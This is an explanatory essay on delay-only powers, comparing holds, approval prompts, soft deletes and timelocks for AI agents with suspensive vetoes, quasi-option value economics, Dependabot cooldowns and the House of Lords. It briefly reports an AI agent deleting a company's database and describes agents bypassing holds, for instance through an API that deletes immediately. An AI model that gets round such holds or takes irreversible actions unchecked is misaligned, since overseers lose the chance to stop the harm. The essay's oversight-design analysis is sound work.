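# Delay-only powers over fast autonomous decision-makers: what they change and how they are bypassed

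## What a delay-only power is

A delay-only power is a right to postpone a decision for a limited time, but not to refuse it. For example, an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools) might ask a hosting platform to delete a database while clearing out a company's cloud account. The platform would wait 48 hours, then delete the database unless somebody cancelled. This example is invented, but the software company PocketOS did lose a database to an AI agent in 2026.

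How much the 48-hour wait protects the company depends on whether someone sees the warning and can act on it in time. If the warning goes to an inbox that only the agent reads, or arrives on a Friday evening when the one person with the right password is away until Monday, the company still loses its database, two days later than it would have without the wait.

### The five parts of a delay power

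The 48 hours are a hold, the time during which somebody has announced or requested an action but it has not taken effect. Any delay power has five parts: what triggers the hold, who (if anyone) is notified, how long it lasts, who can act while it lasts, and an expiry rule that determines whether the action then proceeds, lapses or stays held.

The same parts describe much older arrangements. A suspensive veto is a delay-only power that one body holds over another body's decision. Britain's House of Lords has one over most bills under the Parliament Acts, and the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) puts the delay at 13 months or more. An absolute veto, by contrast, is a right to block a decision permanently. A waiting period is a delay that a rule applies to every decision of a certain kind, whether or not anyone objects. Blockchain organisations write theirs into software as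 a timelock, which makes an approved transaction wait before it can run. Stock exchanges use a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move beyond a set limit, without anyone having to object.

Two more devices come from software. An approval prompt stops an agent until a person allows or refuses one action. A soft delete hides data at once but destroys it only after a set time, so somebody can still undo the deletion before then.

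| Power | Trigger | Who gets notice | Length of the hold | Who can act during it | Expiry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspensive veto | The holder objects | The body that made the decision | A fixed term, or until a second vote | The deciding body, which can amend, drop or repeat its decision | The decision proceeds if that body insists |
| Waiting period | Any decision of the kind | Depends on the rule | A fixed term | The person who decided, by withdrawing | The decision proceeds |
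| Approval prompt | An agent requests an action that needs permission | The user | Until the user answers | The user, by allowing or refusing | The action usually stays held |
| Soft delete | A delete request | Depends on the service | A fixed term, with the data already hidden | Anyone with the right to restore | The service destroys the data |
| Absolute veto | The holder refuses | The body that made the decision | No end | The holder, by giving way | None: the refusal stands |

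A person who can cancel an action during a hold has more than a delay-only power. In the database case, the account's owner has a veto with a deadline, since they can refuse the deletion outright within 48 hours. A colleague who sees the warning but has no login gets only the extra time. The platform's power is strictly delay-only, because it has to carry out the deletion once the time is up.

Approval prompts put the user in the owner's position. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found them in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined in April 2026. The most common control on AI agents thus formally gives the user a full right to refuse. In practice that right can weaken, because a single coding task can set off dozens of prompts, and Wang and colleagues describe users who turn into "OK-button machines".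 This decline in a reviewer's attention as approval prompts accumulate is called approval fatigue. A user who clicks yes without reading still has a veto, but it only delays the agent by about two seconds.

A power's label can also mislead in the other direction, when a veto called suspensive can defeat a bill as well as delay it. ConstitutionNet's *Suspensive Veto* calls a veto suspensive when the majority that passed a bill can override the veto by passing the bill again. Bulmer (2017), in *Presidential Veto Powers*, uses the word for any veto that holds a bill for a set period, and gives the example of Ecuador, where the president can block a bill for a year, after which the legislature can insist on it with a two-thirds vote. An Ecuadorian bill with 60 per cent support would still fail after the year's delay.

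Expiry rules differ just as much. Constitutions have had to spell them out because presidents sometimes neither sign a bill nor return it, and Bulmer compares the results. In Argentina the bill counts as approved after ten working days. In Benin silence counts as a veto, which an absolute majority of the legislature can override. In the United States the bill becomes law after ten days unless Congress has adjourned, in which case it lapses. Austria sets no deadline, and a bill cannot become law there without the president's approval, so the president can refuse a bill by delaying it indefinitely.

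Designers of controls for AI agents face the same choice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes several ways to interrupt an agent, which differ in how the interruption ends. A "pause" can have a timeout, after which the agent resumes. An "escalate" sends the decision to a person or a more senior system, and the agent stays suspended until an answer comes. A "defer" waits for some condition to hold, and if the deadline passes first, the control software re-evaluates the case. A sleeping reviewer would lose the database under a pause with a timeout but keep it under an escalation.

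All of this assumes that the action goes through the hold. A bypass is any route by which an action takes effect without waiting out its hold. For example, if the platform's website imposes the 48-hour hold but its API deletes immediately, an agent that uses the API bypasses the hold, even without bad intent.

### Four ways a wait can change the outcome

During a hold, the decision-maker may reconsider or concede something to save time, other people may protect themselves, or a higher authority may intervene. If none of these happens, the action takes effect as planned, only later.

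The traditional argument for delay is that it allows reconsideration. According to Bulmer, Ecuador's one-year rule is meant to let passions cool and bring more people into the debate. Bulmer also gives a more practical reason why even a weak veto can defeat a bill. When a majority is unsure or divided, the delay lets legislators change their minds or regroup without losing face. Against a united and determined majority, the same veto is mostly symbolic.

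A concession is different because the decision-maker can make it without changing their mind. Presidents can move a bill closer to what they want just by credibly threatening to veto it. A threat of delay can also win changes, but only when delay would hurt the decision-maker. A government with one year left before an election has more reason to trade an amendment for an early vote than one with four years left, which can wait.

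Self-protection reduces the damage without changing the decision. If the company's customers hear about the coming deletion, they can download their records, but the database is still deleted on schedule. They need notice, enough time and access to their own data, but no authority over the platform.

The last route needs an escalation right, which is the right to send a pending action to someone with authority to stop it. Ireland's president, for example, can refer a bill to the Supreme Court after hearing a council of advisers, and the court can stop the bill by finding it unconstitutional. In the database case, the colleague without a login escalates by telephoning the account's owner in hour thirty, which works if the owner answers.

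### How an AI agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text, and it becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the process. The developer lists the available operations and their inputs. The model then produces a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and fills in its inputs. For example, a call might name the delete tool and give the identifier of the database. Other software, usually the developer's own, reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or something else ends the cycle.

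The model never runs anything itself, so there is always a gap between its request and the action, and a hold is software that lengthens this gap. The developer doesn't always control the gap. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and has usually finished before the developer's program sees the request, so the developer can't add a hold. Tallam calls the moment a tool call leaves the system "action commit". Until then, the action can be stopped within the system, but afterwards someone has to repair its effects, which may not be possible.

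In this cycle, a model waiting for a tool result computes nothing until the software sends it the next input, whereas a legislator can keep thinking about a delayed bill. After 48 hours, the model has the same information as before and will probably make the same request, unless someone has added a new fact or an objection. The agent also loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to concede anything. The company running it does lose time, and may give up the oversight to save time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) raises this danger for cases where one held action blocks a whole chain of work, and recommends software that traces which planned steps depend on the held action and lets the others continue.

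### Speed and irreversibility

Two separate problems with agents make people want a hold, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses each in turn. Agents that work at superhuman speed and scale are hard for people to monitor, and those that take irreversible actions may leave no safe state to return the system to.

An agent that spends all day writing one e-mail to a customer still needs a hold before it sends the e-mail, because nobody can call the e-mail back afterward. An agent that makes a thousand edits a minute to a private document with a full version history doesn't need one, because a person can review the edits next week and undo the bad ones.

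An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as an action with no remedy or none at a tolerable cost. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first. If only the hosting platform's staff can restore it, the company depends on their willingness and availability. A backup also can't reverse a disclosure, because people who read a message still know what it said after it is deleted.

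A reversible action can also become harder to reverse over time. After an agent had edited files, Waghmare and Sufi had software restore them from saved copies. In the tests where someone else had since worked on the file, restoring the whole copy brought back the original text but erased the later work.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 0.8 per cent of actions as irreversible in a sample of nearly a million tool calls, though it saw each call in isolation and some may have been simulations. The tools available to agents look more dangerous than their average use. Waghmare and Sufi provisionally placed 115 of the 536 agent tools in a registry in the least recoverable of five classes. If the irreversible share is as low as 0.8 per cent, and software can identify those actions in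 advance, holding all of them would interrupt few steps.

Speed is harder to handle with a hold. A hold gives a reviewer two days to consider one deletion, however quickly the agent decided on it, but if the agent makes five hundred requests an hour, the hold only postpones the backlog. Some harm also never appears as a single request. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes streams of low-stakes actions whose combined effect can be severe. A hold needs an identifiable action to attach to, and such a stream may not contain one.

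### Meaningful oversight

Oversight of an agent is meaningful when there is a real chance that someone will notice a harmful action, judge it correctly and stop it in time. All three have to happen in the same case. If an agent starts deleting a database, for example, oversight fails when the reviewer notices the deletion but thinks it is routine, or sees the danger but cannot reach the cancel button.

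According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. A delay-only power provides only the time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets stricter conditions, and time is not among them. The overseer must be able to make a relevant difference, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions (attentive and awake, for instance) and want to prevent the harm. "Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing, don't count. By that standard, a person who can only postpone an action can do little more than watch, unless the delay lets them reach somebody who can stop it or protect the people it would harm.

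Even when the button works, a reviewer can lose control if the agent asks too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking about an irreversible action after committing it as "notification rather than control". The number of approval prompts therefore reveals little about safety. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe.

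Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires more than a power to delay. Providers must build high-risk AI systems so that overseers can override or reverse an output and stop the system in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues think this is naive about agents because it assumes that people can follow the system's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically possible. The Act also does little to make businesses that use high-risk systems carry out the oversight measures, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

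## When waiting is worth its cost

A hold delays good actions along with bad ones, so it has a downside even when it works. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for irreversible land development. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher argued that uncertainty about environmental costs is generally a reason to restrict such development. Henry reached a similar result the same year. The extra value they found in waiting, now called quasi-option value, is the value of what a decision-maker may learn by putting off an irreversible choice.

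### The value of learning before committing

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows what the farm would earn, but not what the forest is worth, which depends on things like undiscovered genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits to find out can therefore get 320 if the forest is valuable and 140 if it is ordinary. An owner who clears it today loses the chance of getting 320.

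Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define this gain by comparing two situations in which the owner leaves the land alone today. In one, the owner learns the land's value before the next decision and can pick the better use in each case. In the other, the owner learns nothing and has to pick whichever use is better on average. If P and D are the future values of preserving and developing the land, and E stands for the average over what might happen, then:

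quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The value of learning more before choosing how to use land is never negative, because picking the best use case by case does at least as well on average as picking one use for all cases. Land that the owner develops today is worth the same whether or not waiting would have brought new information, since there is nothing left to decide. The prospect of learning can therefore make waiting more attractive, but never less.

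Fisher and Hanemann apply this to a partly hypothetical case, a remote Mexican mountainside where a search had found a wild perennial relative of corn. They put the expected future benefits of development at $3.1 billion, against $0.8 billion for preservation. The chance to learn by waiting is still worth $0.328 billion, so the land should be developed only if the immediate gain exceeds that amount. Someone who ignored the value of learning would develop it for any immediate gain.

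Fisher and Hanemann's proof shows only that learning strengthens the case for waiting. If the loss from waiting is large enough, acting now is still better. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) summarises the early work as showing that a decision-maker will delay "even when there is a cost to waiting", but that holds only when the loss is small enough.

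### A worked example

An invented example shows how a hold can be worth more than acting immediately. Suppose an irreversible action has a 0.7 probability of being worth +100 and a 0.3 probability of being worth −150. Acting now is worth 25 on average (70 minus 45). If waiting reduces the value by 10 but reveals which kind of action it is, and somebody then stops the bad ones, waiting is worth 60 on average (70 from the good actions, minus 10 for the delay).

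If the action will go ahead whatever anyone learns, waiting is worth only 15. The same harm still happens, only later, and waiting causes a loss of 10. A person with a delay-only power is in this position when they have nobody to call who could stop the action.

Most holds fall in between. If somebody stops a bad action with probability *s*, waiting is worth 15 + 45*s*, which is more than 25 only when *s* is above about 22 per cent. Researchers have measured how often human reviewers stop bad actions, so *s* can be estimated from their results.

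The success rate *s* covers noticing, judging and stopping the action together, so 22 per cent is harder to reach than it may sound. If each step succeeds 60 per cent of the time once the previous one has, *s* is 21.6 per cent, and the hold does slightly more harm than good.

In general, *s* has to exceed the cost of waiting divided by the expected loss from bad actions (their probability times the damage each one does). The break-even point moves a lot when the assumptions change:

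| Change to the example | Value of acting now | *s* needed for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 22% |
| Waiting costs 20 | 25 | 44% |
| The reviewer also stops 10% of good actions | 25 | 38% |
| Only 10% of actions are bad | 75 | 67% |
| Someone can undo a bad action at a total cost of 20 | 64 | Waiting never pays |

Delay holds up good actions as well as bad ones, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what share of actions are bad. If waiting loses 10 per action and fewer than about 7 per cent of actions are bad, delay does more harm than good even with a perfect reviewer. A company that holds everything its AI agent does is probably below that threshold, so it would do better to hold only the kinds of action that often go badly wrong.

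Reversible actions need less delay because the hold protects against a smaller loss. If putting a mistake right costs 20, it is cheaper to act at once and fix the mistakes than to make every action wait. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes the same point for the extreme case in which a firm can fully reverse an investment, where uncertainty has no effect on when it should invest. But the cost of 20 has to include any harm done before someone notices the mistake.

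A hold can be worthwhile even when nobody can stop the action, because the people affected can use the time to protect themselves. If customers save enough of their records before a deletion to cut the loss from 150 to 100, waiting is worth 30, which is more than acting now is worth.

All these results depend on rough estimates of probabilities and damage, and errors in those estimates can easily matter more than theoretical details. The OECD describes a similar result from a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which quasi-option value justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

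### Two kinds of option value

In the worked example, quasi-option value is 45, the difference between waiting with full information (60) and waiting with none (15). The economists Dixit and Pindyck use a different quantity, also called option value, which measures how much better off people are if they can wait than if they must act now or never. In the example, that is 60 minus 25, or 35.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, relates the two measures. Quasi-option value assumes the decision-maker waits and measures what the learning adds, whereas Dixit and Pindyck's option value also counts what is lost by not acting now. The difference matters when delay causes large losses. If waiting reduced the payoff by 50 in the example, it would be worth 20 even with a perfect reviewer, so acting now would be better. Quasi-option value would still be 45, but Dixit and Pindyck's option value would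 be zero.

A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify a hold. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, makes a related distinction between quasi-option value and the value of information in the decision as a whole. Information is worth nothing to an owner who will develop the land today regardless, but quasi-option value can still be positive because it is calculated as if the owner had waited.

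Dixit and Pindyck's option value and quasi-option value differ even when both favour waiting. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) compares them for a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 this year, and next year the price will move to either 100 or 300 and stay there. The factory is worth 600 if the owner builds it now and 773 if the owner waits to see the price, so Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 173. Quasi-option value is 227, because an owner who waited without learning the price would get 545.

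### How long to wait

Extending a hold is worthwhile only if it raises *s*, the chance of stopping a bad action, by enough to cover the extra cost. Suppose that each day of waiting costs 5 in the example, and that *s* is 60 per cent after one day, 80 per cent after two and 85 per cent after three. The net value of waiting is then 47 for one day, 51 for two and 48 for three, so the hold should last two days.

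Software projects already face this choice. Most programs rely on packages that other people publish, and tools such as GitHub's Dependabot propose an update when a new version appears. An attacker who steals a publisher's password can release a malicious version and let these tools spread it. In September 2025, somebody did this to a group of packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week, and the malicious versions were online for about two hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that Dependabot now waits at least three days before it proposes a routine update. The project doesn't need its own reviewer, because it relies on other people to find malicious versions and get them removed during the wait.

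A three-day delay looks long enough for this kind of attack. In *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for no more than 2.5 days where the removal time was known. A fourth day would add to the drawbacks of waiting without adding protection against attacks like these. But in an earlier review by William Woodruff, described in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the attack window was a week or longer in two of the ten attacks.

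Many projects wait longer than three days. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 64 per cent of projects that set a general delay chose seven days. This isn't strong evidence that seven is the right number, because 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security followed a warning from an automated checker, so many projects may not have weighed the options themselves.

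### Learning without acting

Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the owner learns doesn't depend on developing the land, and they call this assumption very important. It fits their example of wild corn, which scientists can study only if nobody develops its habitat. In other cases, people learn mainly by acting, so waiting may teach them nothing.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that holds on software updates protect the people who wait only because others install the new version straight away, get hacked and raise the alarm. If everybody waited three days, the alarm would come three days later and the hold would protect nobody. GitHub would reply that package maintainers, security researchers and automated scanners can examine a release before most people install it. The objection is therefore much stronger for attacks that people discover only through the damage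 they do than for those a scanner can spot.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. If an agent asks to delete a database, a colleague can use the wait to check whether anyone still needs it. If the agent wants to send a new kind of e-mail to 50,000 customers, a two-day wait won't show whether they will find it annoying, so it would be better to send it to 50 of them first.

### When the wait does the damage

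So far waiting has done little harm, but some actions are urgent repairs. An agent might want to shut off a server because an intruder is copying customer records from it. Holding that action for 48 hours could do more damage than the shutdown itself, and the damage would be just as permanent. In the worked example, a hold can't be worthwhile once the cost of waiting reaches 45, even with a perfect reviewer. The blockchain lending service Compound had this problem when it found a fault in its software and had to wait out its own mandatory delay before repairing it.

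The OECD discusses the same difficulty in climate policy. Governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions if warming turns out to be less serious than they feared, which is a reason to wait for better science. But they also can't reverse the warming that happens while they wait. Because both acting and waiting have irreversible effects, the theory no longer favours waiting by default, and governments have to compare the expected losses.

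One answer is to exempt urgent actions, as GitHub does by exempting security fixes from its three-day wait on updates. But anyone who can get an action classed as urgent can then bypass the hold. It may be safer to let the reversible part of a repair go ahead at once and hold the rest. For instance, the agent could disconnect the server immediately and wait for approval before wiping it.

Waiting also gives an adversary time. If a company announces that it will close a suspicious account in 48 hours, the intruder knows how long they have left. A patient attacker can outlast the hold. GitHub accepts that its cooldown does little against hidden code that stays dormant after release. Tanaka and colleagues cite the backdoor that an attacker planted in XZ Utils, a widely used software package, in 2024 after a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust.

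This makes the figures on how quickly people catch poisoned releases less reassuring. Few projects were waiting when most of those attacks took place, so attackers had little reason to be patient. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of the 1,462 popular projects they sampled had adopted Dependabot's cooldown by the end of April 2026. Now that three days is the default, an attacker has a reason to write code that does nothing suspicious until the fourth day. A value of *s* that comes from past attacks, or from honest mistakes, may be too high for an attacker who knows how long the hold lasts.

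### Where the economic result fails

The claim that the prospect of learning more favours keeping options open is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to delete a database or make a payment. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a short proof for this case. The claim can fail when the choice is how much to do.

Epstein's main example is a person dividing their wealth between spending now and saving for later, who will soon learn more about investment returns. Spending is irreversible, which is a reason to spend less today and keep more money available. But better information also makes the remaining savings go further, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how much people dislike taking risks with a given share of their wealth. People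 who expect to learn more save more if this measure is below one and less if it is above one.

Epstein sees a similar ambiguity in a firm's decision to buy machinery. If the firm can easily use workers in place of machines, the prospect of learning more about prices leads it to buy fewer machines now. Otherwise, it may buy more. But Narain and colleagues argue that a firm that can't easily make this swap keeps more options open by buying more machines, because it can then choose from a wider range of output later. On their definition of flexibility, the original result still holds.

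Narain and colleagues accept that it fails in two other cases, which they consider rather special. In one, benefits fall and then rise again as the action gets larger. In the other, the saver cares a great deal about keeping spending steady from one period to the next. They attribute the second failure to this preference, not to risk aversion.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) find a stricter condition for a product that may turn out to be harmful. The prospect of better science justifies cutting consumption early only if people's "prudence", the strength of their urge to save when the future is uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Narain and colleagues reply that this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

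The exception that matters most for AI agents comes from *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009). Early models treated reversal as impossible and found that the prospect of better information was a reason to do less today. Salanié and Treich let the decision-maker reverse course at a cost that rises smoothly with the size of the change, and found that this result usually disappears. Better information later may then justify doing either more or less today, depending on the exact shape of the costs. Many of an agent's actions can be reversed in this way. If it moves some of a company's files to a new system, for example, staff can move them back, but the work grows with the number of files. The prospect of learning more next week doesn't by itself mean that the agent should move fewer files today.

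## Delay powers over governments

Delay can also win concessions from a decision-maker in a hurry, even if nobody learns anything during the wait. Upper houses of parliament have relied on this for more than a century, so they are a good example of how much a body can gain when it can delay decisions but not block them.

### Why the eventual winner makes concessions

When two chambers disagree about a bill, they usually send it back and forth until they agree or some rule ends the exchange. Political scientists call this the navette, French for "shuttle". Tsebelis and Money (1997), in *A model of intercameral bargaining*, treat each chamber as a single player and place the disagreement on a line, with one chamber's preferred version of the bill at each end. They borrow the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model of two players dividing a dollar. A chamber's share of the dollar represents how close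 the final bill is to its preferred version.

The players settle because they are impatient. Each values a dollar in the next round at a fraction of a dollar now. Economists call this fraction the player's discount factor, and it is close to 1 for a patient player.

An invented example shows how this helps the weaker chamber. Suppose a dollar in the next round is worth 80 cents today to the lower house and 90 cents to the upper house. The lower house makes the first proposal, the upper house can reply with its own, and if the lower house rejects the reply, it can impose whatever it likes. The way to solve the game is to start at the end:

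1. In the last round, the lower house takes the whole dollar.
2. One round earlier, the upper house makes the offer. The lower house will accept 80 cents, because the full dollar is worth only that much to it if it has to wait. The upper house keeps 20 cents.
3. In the first round, the lower house can foresee all this. Twenty cents in the next round is worth 18 cents to the upper house now, so the lower house offers 18 cents and keeps 82.

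The upper house can't refuse the bill, but it still gets 18 per cent of what is in dispute. Its share is *u*(1 − *l*), where *l* and *u* are the discount factors of the lower and upper houses, so nearly all of its power comes from the lower house's impatience. If waiting a round reduced the dollar's value to the lower house by only 5 cents, the upper house would get 4.5 cents. If the lower house didn't mind waiting at all, the upper house would get nothing.

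The upper house's share also depends on the number of rounds. One more exchange of proposals before the lower house can impose its version would raise that share from 18 cents to 31. If the exchanges could continue indefinitely, the upper house would get 64 cents, more than half, because it is more patient than the lower house.

In this version of the model, both chambers can see how the bargaining would end, so they settle in the first round and nobody waits. A chamber with a strong power of delay might therefore hardly ever use it, which makes it hard to judge the power by how often it is used.

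Actual delays occur when the upper house is unsure how impatient the lower house is. Tsebelis and Money (1997), in *The outcomes of intercameral bargaining*, predict that the chambers will need more rounds of bargaining when this uncertainty is greater. A lower house in a hurry gains by pretending that it can wait, and the upper house can test the claim only by holding out. The upper house can also bluff. Tsebelis and Money's earlier article, *Bicameral Negotiations* (1995), gives the example of a senate that wants a somewhat smaller budget deficit and opens by demanding no deficit at all.

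### The evidence from France

Tsebelis and Money tested their predictions on French legislation from 1959 to 1986. The National Assembly, France's lower house, has the final say. If the two chambers can't agree, a joint committee looks for a compromise, and if that fails, the government can ask the Assembly to decide alone.

France made a good test because its Senate's politics changed little while control of the Assembly passed from the Gaullists to a broader coalition and then to the Socialists. Changes in the bargaining should therefore come mostly from the Assembly. Tsebelis and Money couldn't observe impatience directly, so they inferred it from the strength and breadth of the governing coalition.

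French records also don't show how many rounds each bill took. As a substitute, *Bicameral Negotiations* used the share of laws on which the chambers agreed within one or two rounds, before any joint committee met. It reports that the results support the model, which predicts slower agreement when the Assembly's make-up leaves the Senate less sure how impatient the Assembly is.

This evidence covers 28 years of legislation, but it has three weaknesses. The statistical tests stop in 1980, so they leave out the years when a left-wing Assembly faced a right-wing Senate and the two had the most to disagree about. Detailed figures existed only for bills that became law, which excludes bills that died during the delay, and those may be the clearest sign of a delay power's effect. The data also do not test the model's prediction that quick agreement becomes common again once the Left clearly dominates.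 The fitted curve turns upwards only once the Left's share of the Assembly passes a threshold of between 44 and 67 per cent, depending on the version of the model, and that share never exceeded 40.5 per cent in the years tested.

Another difficulty is that a coalition's size doesn't reflect how much a government wants to pass a particular bill, which can vary widely. The article treats 1978 separately because it differed so much from the other years, and notes the unusual number of important laws that year. It accepts that a strict test would have to account for the importance of bills.

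Individual laws offer more direct evidence of concessions. *The process of intercameral bargaining* (Tsebelis and Money, 1997) follows six French laws passed between 1971 and 1981, and gives three reasons why a chamber might be impatient: its members want to look efficient, they need to resolve a fiscal or political crisis, or they fear the bill will lose supporters. In 1974, parliament passed a reform of the state broadcaster in as little as ten days, and the Senate won many concessions on it. The Senate had failed to get what it wanted on a bill about shops and crafts a year earlier.

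That fits the idea of a hurried government making concessions to save time. But senators might also have known more about broadcasting, or the president's preferences might have decided both cases. Tsebelis and Money consider explanations of both kinds, and six laws are too few to rule them out with much confidence.

French governments can also partly bypass the delay by declaring a bill urgent when time is short, which reduces the number of rounds. In the invented example, cutting one exchange would bring the upper house's share back down from 31 cents to 18.

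### The House of Lords

Before 1911, Britain's unelected House of Lords could veto bills. After it blocked much of a Liberal government's programme and then rejected the 1909 budget, the Parliament Act 1911 replaced its veto over most bills with a two-year delay. The Parliament Act 1949 cut this to one year, spread over two parliamentary sessions instead of three, according to the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005).

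The Lords kept stronger powers in some areas and lost almost all its power in others. According to Russell (2010), in *A Stronger Second Chamber?*, about a third of bills start in the Lords, which still has an absolute veto over them.

| Measure | Power of the Lords |
|---|---|
| Most bills that start in the House of Commons | Delay of about a year |
| Money bills, which deal only with tax and spending | Delay of one month |
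| Bills that start in the Lords | Absolute veto |
| Secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under existing Acts | Absolute veto |
| A bill to extend a parliament beyond five years | Absolute veto |

The Lords have an absolute veto over bills that start in their House, but a government that meets opposition there can introduce a nearly identical bill in the Commons, where the Parliament Acts apply.

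To override the Lords, the Commons must pass the bill in two successive sessions, with at least a year between its second reading (the first main debate) in the first session and its third reading (the final vote) in the second. The Lords must also receive it at least a month before each session ends. These conditions produce the 13-month minimum delay, according to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*.

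The bill must also stay almost the same, even though the power to delay is meant to encourage second thoughts. The Commons can update it for the time that has passed, include amendments the Lords made in the first session, and send the Lords other ideas as suggestions. But if MPs rewrite the bill during the wait, they lose the right to override the Lords.

Nobody knows at the start exactly how long the delay will last. *Making the law*, a chapter of the Royal Commission's 2000 report on reforming the Lords, defends this uncertainty on the grounds that a fixed date would give the government less reason to settle, because ministers could wait for it. A government can secure the minimum delay by ending the second session early, but that could disrupt the rest of its programme.

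### What the delay is supposed to achieve

The shorter delay of 1949 resulted from a dispute about the purpose of delay. Clement Attlee's Labour government wanted to nationalise the iron and steel industry late in its term and expected the Lords, which had a Conservative majority, to block the legislation, so in 1947 it introduced a bill to shorten the delay. The party leaders met in 1948 to seek a compromise but remained three months apart. The Conservatives wanted at least 12 months from the Commons' third reading. Labour would accept nine months from third reading or a year from second reading, whichever was longer.

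The talks failed because the two sides disagreed about what should happen during the delay. According to the House of Lords Library, Labour thought each chamber should have time to consider the other's amendments, which in effect meant time for the Commons to reconsider. The Conservatives thought that when the voters' view was in doubt, the public should have time to learn about the issue and make its opinion felt, though not necessarily through an election.

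These purposes call for delays of different lengths. MPs can read a set of amendments in a few weeks. Millions of people need much longer to hear about a bill, form a view and put pressure on their representatives, and the delay works only if somebody publicises the dispute.

Labour had to wait out the existing two-year delay to shorten it. The 1911 Act required three sessions as well as two years, so the government called an extra session that lasted only six weeks. The Commons passed the bill for the last time two years and three days after first giving it a second reading. Some constitutional lawyers, including William Wade, later argued that the 1949 Act was invalid because the Commons and the monarch had used powers delegated by the 1911 Act to enlarge those powers. Britain's highest court rejected that argument in 2005, in a challenge to the Hunting Act, which banned hunting with dogs.

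The Lords still won a concession on steel. The new Act would have covered the Iron and Steel Bill, but the government never used it for the bill. It agreed to wait until after the next general election to appoint the corporation that would run the industry. This was close to the Conservatives' stated purpose for delay, since voters would have their say before the change took effect.

### Seven Acts in more than a century

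The Institute for Government counts only seven Acts, other than money bills, that became law without the Lords' consent. Three passed under the 1911 rules and four have passed since, on war crimes, European elections, the age of consent and hunting. Russell counts three from 1911 to 1999, but *Making the law* names five from that period.

Even an Act on this list could fail because of the delay. The Government of Ireland Act, which would have given Ireland its own parliament, became law in 1914 after the Lords had held it up for two years. Parliament suspended it when the First World War broke out and repealed it in 1920. Without the delay, it could have taken effect before the war.

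The count also leaves out bills that governments gave up on. *Making the law* mentions two bills on voting, from 1917 and 1931, that the Lords rejected and nobody brought back. Other bills passed on the second attempt with the Lords' agreement, including the one that nationalised the aircraft and shipbuilding industries in 1977. The chapter concludes that the Parliament Acts probably influenced how both sides handled most contentious bills, down to individual amendments.

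Some influence does not appear in the voting record. Russell points out that a government may drop a proposal it expects the Lords to resist, or agree changes in private before anyone votes. The bargaining model predicts this when both sides know each other well.

But a low count could equally mean that the Lords is weak. If peers (its members) know that the Commons can override them, they may see little point in resisting, and Russell says they usually backed down during the twentieth century. To tell the two explanations apart, Russell looked at how often the Lords defeated the government, mostly on amendments, and how ministers responded.

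| Period | Government | Average defeats per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Labour | 75 |
| 1979–97 | Conservative | 11 to 15, depending on the parliament |
| 1997–99 | Labour | 27 |
| 1999–2001 | Labour | 24 |
| 2001–05 | Labour | 63 |
| 2005–07 | Labour | 43 |

The Lords' legal power to delay bills stayed the same throughout these years, but its willingness to use its position changed. In 1999, Labour removed 667 hereditary members, most of whom were expected to side with the Conservatives. Russell concludes that this made the Lords stronger, partly because the remaining members felt they had more right to challenge the government and no party now had a majority there. Many commentators had expected the removal to leave a compliant chamber.

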